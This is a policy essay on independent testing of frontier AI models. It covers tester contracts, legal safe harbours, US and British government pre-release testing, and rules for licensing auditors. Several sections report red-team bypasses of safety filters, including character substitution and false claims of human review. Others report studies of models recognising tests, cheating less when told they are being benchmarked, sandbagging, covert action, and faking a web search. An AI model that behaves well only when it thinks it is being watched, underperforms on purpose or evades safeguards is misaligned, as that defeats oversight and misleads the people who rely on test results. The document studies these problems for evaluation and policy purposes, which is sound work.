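A contract should name the model versions, the permitted tests and the person responsible for checking the isolation. A scope that is too narrow could prevent testers from following up a surprising result, so they also need a quick way to request a wider one.

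Confidentiality clauses usually protect the company's trade secrets and require testers to delete data when testing ends. Hurel and colleagues also suggest a ban on collecting the model's answers to train an imitation of it, and a non-compete clause against using the company's intellectual property to compete with it. The non-compete clause should stop testers from building a rival model but not from testing one, since most testers work for several developers.

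The hardest clauses concern publication. A developer has good reasons to review a draft, which may contain factual errors, trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. But if the review has no deadline, the developer can use it to delay an embarrassing report until after the release. The contract should set a deadline and list the only permitted reasons for removing material. Testers should be free to publish unfavourable conclusions and to disclose that the company removed material. SecureBio's rules, which let developers remove confidential business information but not bad results, are a good template.

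Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. Hurel and colleagues propose that testers report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. This lets the developer fix the problem, but a developer close to a release has a reason to play it down. The contract should therefore let testers inform a government institute as well. The public report can state how serious the problem was, how long it took to find and whether the developer fixed it, without giving the method.

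The AI Evaluator Forum, a recently founded group of testing organisations, has written AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such arrangements. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. In a contract, independence means that the developer can't control the conclusions, access means that testers get enough to support their claims, and transparency means that readers learn the terms and limits of the work. These conditions would rule out the worst contracts, but a test could meet them and still be weak. For example, a team with three days and black-box access might honestly report that it could conclude very little.

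Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents is an example of a more generous contract. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. METR therefore has no right to more time, though Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

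Other contracts should also make clear what employees may tell testers. A company can legitimately limit what its staff share, but if the limits are unclear, employees will probably protect themselves by sharing less, and the testers won't know what they are missing. The contract should name the employees who may speak to testers, list what they may discuss and appoint someone who can quickly decide doubtful cases. It should also forbid the company from punishing anyone for disclosures that those terms allow.

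### Researchers without a contract

Many people who look for flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so even careful research can violate those terms. The company could close the researcher's account or sue.

In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and about a copyright law against breaking digital locks. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who only types unusual prompts. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and testing whether a model gives dangerous biology advice might not count as security research.

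Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, ask developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows company disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) or suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, adds proposals for standard flaw reports, company programmes to receive them and a shared system for passing them on. Sharing matters because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

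Longpre and colleagues propose that protection depend on conduct, so that bad actors could not gain it just by claiming to be researchers. Researchers would have to follow published rules, avoid harming users or invading their privacy, and report flaws responsibly. To protect researchers' accounts, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or give suspended users reasons and a fair appeal.

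This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court or company can examine afterwards what someone did, and a person who tried to make a weapon would gain nothing from a promise that covers only good-faith research. The objection is stronger for account suspensions. If a company left an account open while its user tried hundreds of ways to get help with a pathogen, a real attacker would get those extra attempts too. In biology, it makes sense to require approval beforehand and to let the company suspend anyone without it while it reviews the case. Some good researchers will lose time as a result, particularly those without a university's support.

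A company's promise also binds only that company. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and it doesn't cover damage to anyone else. If a volunteer ran a hacking agent with an open internet connection and the agent entered a hospital's network, the developer's safe harbour wouldn't protect the volunteer from legal action by the hospital.

### Access rules for one biology red team

Suppose five specialists from a nonprofit have 20 business days to attack the biology safeguards of an unreleased model. They need both the release version, with its filters on, and the helpful-only version, with the filters off. The contract could contain these rules:

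1. The team may try any prompt on the release version. On the helpful-only version, it may work only on 60 agreed tasks, which use harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The company answers requests for more tasks within one working day.
2. An independent body vets the five testers, who log in with personal hardware keys.
3. The testers use the release version from their own office. They use the helpful-only version in a room at the company, on a computer that can't copy files.
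4. Neither version has internet access, and both sides confirm this in writing before the first session.
5. The company logs every session, but only its security staff may read the logs, and only to investigate an alert. Nobody may use the team's prompts for training, except to fix a flaw that the team has reported.
6. All accounts expire on day 20. If the company changes the safeguards, the team gets five more days to test them.
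7. A tester who finds a serious weakness makes only the attempts needed to confirm it, and reports it to the company and a government institute within 24 hours.
8. Either side may stop the test at once. The team may publish the fact that the company stopped it.
9. The company has ten business days to review the report. It may remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, with a reason for each cut, but may not change the conclusions. The government institute decides disputes about dangerous details.
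10. The company will not sue the testers or close their accounts for work within these rules. It names two employees who may give them confidential information.

The third rule is the most burdensome, since the testers have to travel and can't use their own software in the room. It applies only to the helpful-only version because that version would be the most useful to a thief. The public will soon have the release version, so keeping it in a locked room would waste much of the team's time.

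On day 12, a tester finds a way of wording questions that gets past the filters. She confirms it on three tasks, stops and reports it that afternoon. The company changes the filters on day 18, and the team uses its extra days to test them again. The original wording now fails, but a variation succeeds in two of 40 attempts. The company asks the team to leave this result out of the published report because it could help an attacker. Under the ninth rule, the company can remove the wording but not the result, so the report states that the team found a way around the safeguards in 12 days and that the first fix was incomplete.

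## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The US and British governments test some frontier models before release, and developers take part voluntarily. Government testers can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge, and they don't depend on developers for income. But they answer to politicians, who may favor one company or be hostile to another.

### Executive Order 14409

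President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its testing provisions, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deal only with cyber capability. A model with expert knowledge of virology but no talent for hacking would fall outside them. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up this process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model".
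2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let defenders, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, use the model to strengthen their systems early.

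The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company gave its partners a two-week head start, the government could have the model for up to 44 days before its public release.

An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that 30 days lets developers comply without delaying new models. Thirty days is also longer than most outside testers have had.

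The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer can keep a model from the government and release it anyway, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. But the developer can't refuse to have its model labelled "covered". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, points out that the NSA can apply that label using a benchmark that the company can neither see nor contest. The order provides no appeal and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

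The clause on licensing limits only what the testing section itself authorises, so agencies keep their other legal powers. Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Officials then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government can also pressure companies through federal contracts and research funding.

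A developer that saw this happen to a rival may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That seems roughly right for the largest developers, except that a licensing system normally has published criteria and a right of appeal.

### What is known about the framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework for voluntary testing was complete. The next day, officials went through it with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The administration had not published it by mid-October.

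Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework:

- covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly;
- leaves out open models, and expressly does not restrict them once they are public;
- requires high-security storage for the models under review, with detailed logs of who uses them;
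- limits employees' access to a model during the review;
- involves officials from several parts of the administration instead of a single agency.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the rule on employees to mean that a company might have to limit its own staff's use of a new model while the government examines it. If so, the framework would cover a company's internal use of unreleased models, which most rules on testing ignore. But "employees" might instead mean government employees.

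Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. The results are more relevant because testers examine something close to what customers will use, but testers may then discover a serious problem just when a delay would cost the company most.

The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because publishing the weights is irreversible. The exclusion may change little for the strongest open models, which are Chinese, because their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA, but American developers of open models might have taken part. Nolan reports that some people fear customers will now prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

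The public still doesn't know who the trusted partners are, how a company could become one, or which developers have submitted models. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### How much should be secret?

The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. A White House official told reporters that the administration does not have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

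A secret test would stay out of training data, and the NSA could base its tasks on software flaws and attack methods that are themselves secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a detailed public benchmark could help attackers judge and improve their own systems.

However, outsiders can't check the threshold. Suppose the benchmark has 50 hacking tasks, a model is covered if it solves at least 30, and a new model solves 29. That result could depend on how many attempts the NSA allowed, which tools the model had and whether any tasks were faulty. OpenAI's staff found the flaw in their protein test by reading transcripts, but nobody outside the government could read the transcripts here. If the threshold were too high, dangerous models would miss the review, and outsiders might learn of the mistake only after an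 attack.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If the NSA labelled one company's model and not a rival's, neither the companies nor their customers could tell whether the rival's model was less capable. Because the process is voluntary and secret, a developer could decline to take part without the public knowing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling".

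On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The testing scheme could be divided in the same way. The reasons for keeping the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact passing score, don't apply to who makes the decision, how a company can challenge it or how a bank can become a trusted partner. The government could even describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its Critical level in cybersecurity, without helping attackers much.

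### Who checks the NSA's test

Publishing the procedure would still leave the NSA judging models against its own benchmark. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside body with the right expertise can catch mistakes.

The order is less clear about this than Liu suggests. Three departments develop the benchmark and threshold together, but the order then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean choosing the threshold, deciding about each model, or both. Liu's concern holds in any case, because everyone involved works for the government and none of them has to show the evidence to an outsider.

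Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centres for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. They already do classified work. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

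Another assessor would add time and expense. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But a centre that spent ten days on each model would use up a third of the 30-day window. It would be better for the centre to check the benchmark and threshold before any model arrives, and later review only the models that score close to the threshold, so that most models face no extra delay.

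The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that gets most of its funding from the department might hesitate to criticise the agency's threshold. The proposal is therefore a good way to catch technical errors but a weaker protection against political pressure.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Early access lets a partner fix its own systems before attackers have the same tool, and may also give it a head start over its competitors. If the criteria were published, a company that had been left out could ask why. Publishing them would not take time away from testing or require NIST to reveal anything about the benchmark.

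### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The US government already had a civilian testing centre when Trump signed the June order. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name apparently reflects a 29 September order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The June order doesn't mention the centre and gives NIST, its parent body, only a consulting role.

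The centre gets access to models through agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, agreeing to provide major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not require public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could look for national security risks.

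In earlier tests of Anthropic's safeguards, the centre found that users could get past them by replacing some characters or by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic then fixed those weaknesses.

But the centre has no permanent legal standing and little protection from politics. In April 2026, its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about the cost of five laboratory trials like Active Site's.

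In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also says the centre stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

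Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing. NIST still publishes guidance on testing methods, such as its November draft on uplift studies, but this guidance doesn't include results for particular models.

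Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The centre's recent history suggests that civilian control isn't enough. Congress could also give the centre its own budget, a legal duty to publish and a director with a fixed term.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is also part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament gives it the power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer, so it depends on companies' cooperation, as CAISI does. It could not insist on more than the three working days it had with Claude Opus 4.6, or on any access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The European Commission, by contrast, can now require access to a model when it investigates a serious risk.

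UK AISI has a larger budget than CAISI and tells the public more about its work. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The institute publishes its methods, the results of some tests on named models, and reports on wider trends. It has also released its cyber-range results and an account of the incident in which models it was testing acted against real people.

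| | NSA process under the order | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | No permanent legal standing | No statute of its own |
| Access before release | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Voluntary, under agreements with five companies | Voluntary |
| Main subjects | Hacking | National security risks, including hacking | Biology, chemistry, hacking, safeguards and model behaviour |
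| Published results | None known | Stopped by August 2026 | Some results and methods |
| Power to block a release | None under the order | None | None |

British ministers could probably change much of this without a new law, for example by cutting the institute's budget or telling it to publish less. The institute has been open so far, but that is limited evidence of what it would do if a result embarrassed the government. A statute could protect its right to publish and give it access to models.

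American policy could also affect what the institute gets to test, since most of the models it wants come from American companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the US framework, and that Britain did not respond to questions about this. Conner raises the possibility that the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A complete ban seems unlikely, because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a month after the framework was complete. But if the NSA must see a covered model first, UK AISI may have to wait up to 30 days, and a company in a hurry might release the model before the institute has finished testing it.

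## Why a passed test may not describe the deployed model

A careful test can still mislead the people who rely on its result. The model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. The company may have released a different version from the one it gave the testers, or changed the model after release. Even if the model stays the same, people may find better ways to use or attack it.

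### How often models recognise tests

Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

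Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, 413 of them from tests. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best model 89%. Guessing would give 50%. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The real conversations came mainly from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic.

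Both studies asked the models directly, and models mention tests much less often when nobody asks. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 said it suspected a test about 21% of the time, but could pick out the test 79% of the time when it saw one beside a real conversation. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced such a suspicion in 41.1% of samples in Apollo Research's audit, up from 27.7% for its predecessor.

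If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a pattern inside six open models that distinguished test questions from real conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no written sign of recognising a test, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers would show one. The pattern may partly reflect differences in wording between tests and chats, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested.

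### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3's rate of covert action nearly doubled when researchers removed passages where it speculated about being tested. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have understated its misconduct, though testers would still have seen much of it.

Later results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such passages changed the answers of open reasoning models little or not at all. Another study of open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

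*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

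Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose made its performance worse. For example, a model might act as if a test rewards persistence and push past a warning it would have heeded in real use.

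The conflict may arise partly because the sentence peralice added revealed to Fable 5.2 both that it was taking a benchmark and something about what the benchmark measured. Testers should probably worry less about whether a model recognises a test than about whether it can guess which answer they want.

In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model examined evidence from inside Mythos and found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator can't correct the test results for the effect.

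### What this means for hidden capabilities

Most of these experiments measured conduct, such as cheating or breaking rules, so they don't show that a model has hidden a skill in biology or hacking. Apollo has seen older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately do badly on capability tests, but in scenarios built to see whether they would. None of the studies above found a frontier model hiding a dangerous capability in a real pre-release test.

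If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its low scores are more doubtful than its high ones. A model can't score 56% on a hard virology test without knowing a lot of virology, unless it cheated or had seen the answers. A low score may be the result of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, so a law shouldn't treat it as conclusive.

### How testers respond

Li and colleagues want testers to measure how easily a model can recognise each test as a test, and to report that alongside the result. The developer of the Beam model makes a similar check, comparing how often the model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the rates were similar except in the jailbreak test. This comparison is an easy way to find unrealistic tests, but it misses cases where the model detects signs of a test and doesn't write that down.

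Testers can also make the tests more realistic. 新智元 described an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model showed signs of recognising a test 77–95% of the time when a task contained an obvious safety conflict, but 25–67% of the time when testers presented the task as ordinary engineering or research.

Williams and colleagues test a new model on real conversations that users had with an existing one. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears in the replies. The company can use these counts to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, and check the forecast with the same graders after release. GPT-5.2 rarely classified these simulations as tests, and did so about as often as it misclassified real conversations as tests.

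The forecasts were useful but uneven. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

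Simulation is a poor way to find rare catastrophes. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Ordinary traffic also presumably contains few skilled attackers, so biology and cyber testers still need red-teaming. Outsiders usually lack access to a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of conversations instead, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

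Testers should sometimes decline to give a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that refused to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so frequently that the results would have been unreliable. This appears to be Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6. A refusal is more informative than an unreliable pass, and a law should let testers report a refusal.

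### When customers get a different system

Pre-release testers often receive an unfinished model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to miclchen. More training can change what a model knows and what it refuses to do, so the testers need to repeat at least some of their work on the final version.

The model may also change during the test. Brundage and colleagues list several practical obstacles that evaluators have met:

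- Companies update a model partway through, which invalidates the earlier results.
- They introduce new reasoning settings without warning.
- When demand is high, they substitute a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone.
- Software faults appear only after hours of testing, and very large models take so long to answer that the connection fails.
- Strict limits on requests leave testers with too few answers.

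The direction of the error depends on who gets the weaker model. If testers get it, they will underestimate what the full model could do for an attacker. If a hospital gets it on a busy evening, the hospital's earlier tests will overstate the system's reliability.

A company can change a system's behaviour after release without changing the model's weights. It might connect a new tool, relax a filter, rewrite the system prompt or send some users' questions to another model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also warn that a company runs many versions at once, including internal and customer-specific ones, so an auditor may examine the best-behaved version and miss a riskier one.

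In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of a single model than from one model to the next. A rate measured in a model's first week could therefore be wrong by its tenth. Changes to system prompts may explain part of the variation, and changes in what people used the model for may explain some of the rest.

Testers can detect some unannounced changes with a fingerprint. They regularly send the same prompts and compare the pattern of answers with the pattern from the tested version. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool for this, stampr-AI. A changed fingerprint shows that the system is different, but not whether it is more dangerous.

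### When results go out of date

A test result can become outdated even if the company changes nothing. Someone may publish a better prompt, build software that helps the model work for longer, or connect it to laboratory equipment. People can also give the model more computing time per question, which often improves its answers. A score from January measures what testers could get the model to do with the methods available then, and a determined user may be able to get more from it by June.

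A particular problem with thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model is that this number never changes, while the model's practical abilities grow with the tools and computing time people give it.

### Four remedies

**Fixed retest intervals** are the easiest to enforce because a court only has to check the date. They also ensure that a model is retested even if it hasn't changed. But a change made at a random time goes untested for half the interval on average, or about two months under the proposed Massachusetts rule. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even a limited audit of one system costs $300,000–$600,000. Three a year would cost about $0.9–1.8 million, which is affordable for a company with $500 million in revenue but wasteful if little has changed.

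**Retests triggered by changes** focus effort where it is most likely to matter, but they depend on the company reporting the change and on a definition of which changes count. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on that definition. Ten small updates, none of which requires a retest, could also add up to a very different system. The law should therefore require companies to compare each new version with the last one tested, instead of the one just before it.

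**Continuous monitoring** uses daily automated checks to look for changes in the deployed model. It can catch changes the company doesn't report or hasn't noticed, but only in the behaviour it measures, and it can't replace a month of expert red-teaming.

Brundage and colleagues favour expiry conditions, which state when a report's conclusions stop applying. A report might cover one model version with particular filters and no internet access, for at most six months. Such limits stop a company from citing an old result for a new system, but someone still has to notice when the system has changed.

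### One model from January to June

Suppose outside testers finish testing a model on 12 January. None of their 300 attempts to get past the filters succeeds. Their report covers that version of the model, with those filters and no tools, and expires on 12 July at the latest. Three things then happen:

- On 9 March, the company announces an update that lets the model run code and search scientific databases.
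- On 20 May, it quietly starts using a compressed version during the six busiest hours of the day. This version is worse at refusing dangerous requests.
- On 15 June, a researcher publishes a new way around the filters. The company has changed nothing that day.

The table takes each event separately.

| Remedy | New tools, 9 March | Compressed version, 20 May | New attack, 15 June |
|---|---|---|---|
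| Retest every 120 days | Caught on 12 May | Caught on 9 September, if testers use the model at a busy hour | Caught on 9 September, if testers try the attack |
| Retest after listed changes | Caught at once | Missed unless the company reports it | Missed unless new attacks are on the list |
| Continuous monitoring | Different answers may show up, but not the full new abilities | Caught within about a week | Missed until someone adds the attack to the checks |
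| Expiry conditions | Report lapses at once | Report should lapse, but outsiders don't know | Report lapses on 12 July |

The monitor's operators could miss the May update if they look only at the daily average. Suppose the monitor sends 200 dangerous requests a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. The model normally answers 2% of them, but the compressed version used during the six busy hours answers 10%. The daily average rises only from 2% to 4%, which could look like chance for a day or two. But the number of requests answered during the busy hours rises from about seven a week to about 35.

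No single remedy catches all three events promptly. The best combination is probably a retest after major announced changes, daily monitoring for unannounced ones, and a full retest at least every six months for everything else. Each report should also state the conditions under which it expires. New public attacks should trigger a test of the safeguards, which would take days instead of weeks.

The law also has to specify what happens when a test result lapses. After the March and May updates, the company could go back to the version that passed in January while testers examine the new one. That wouldn't help in June, because the January version has the newly discovered weakness. The company would have to strengthen the filters or restrict access, and neither would work if it had published the weights.

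## Who licenses the testers and certifies the results

A hospital that reads a clean test report on a model usually can't repeat the test, so it has to trust the testers. A law that relies on outside testers therefore needs a way to check that they are competent and independent.

Somebody has to set the standard, run the test, approve the tester and decide whether to release the model. For GPT-6 Astra's coronavirus test, OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the test and decided on the release, and nobody had to approve OpenAI as a tester. The National Security Agency helps write its hacking benchmark and also judges models against it. If different organisations do these jobs, one organisation's mistake or self-interest is less likely to determine the outcome.

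The proposed federal FRONTIER Act and the discussion draft it grew out of, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers' safety measures. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside audits, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose having a separate body oversee accredited private auditors. The table also includes the EU's rules for medical devices for comparison.

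| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who tests or assesses | Who approves the assessor | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Congress in general terms, and the developer in its own framework | A licensed IVO | The Commerce Department's testing centre | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same, with minimum requirements from the Commerce Department | A licensed IVO for the very largest developers | The Commerce Department | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
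| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | The state identifies existing standards, and IVOs propose their own methods | An IVO or another auditor, if anyone hires one | A state agency designates IVOs | The developer |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not defined | An outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody | The developer |
| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | An oversight body, with government approval | Private auditors | An accreditation programme | The developer |
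| EU medical devices, class IIa and above (in force) | Legislators and standards organisations | The manufacturer tests, and a notified body checks | National authorities | The manufacturer, but only with the notified body's approval |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have more say over releases. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), he compares frontier models to aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

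### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the IVO could see unredacted materials and records at any time to judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate. The summary mentions no separate right to run the model. An IVO could hire specialists for part of the work but would remain responsible for all of it.

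An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

Normally the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's other maximum penalties.

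The bill would let federal agencies restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. It might therefore have prevented the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, though officials could have cited a different danger. Compared with those controls, an emergency order has clear time limits and a route of appeal.

The system is weaker when an IVO finds serious problems but no imminent danger. The summary describes no automatic consequence for a framework that an IVO considers inadequate. The Commerce Department would receive the report, and a developer that disagreed could presumably keep its model on the market during the dispute. An IVO might also hesitate to call a risk imminent because that finding could shut down its client's main product.

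The head of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry. These reports could expose an IVO that had come under the industry's influence, but only the Commerce Department could revoke its licence.

The earlier draft would have imposed a broader duty and given the regulator more money. Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed an IVO to check compliance and judge whether the framework was adequate. The Commerce Department's testing centre would have licensed the IVOs, with funding of $100 million a year for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The centre could have revoked a licence for lack of independence or for obsolete methods,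 which is useful because a benchmark can become too easy within months.

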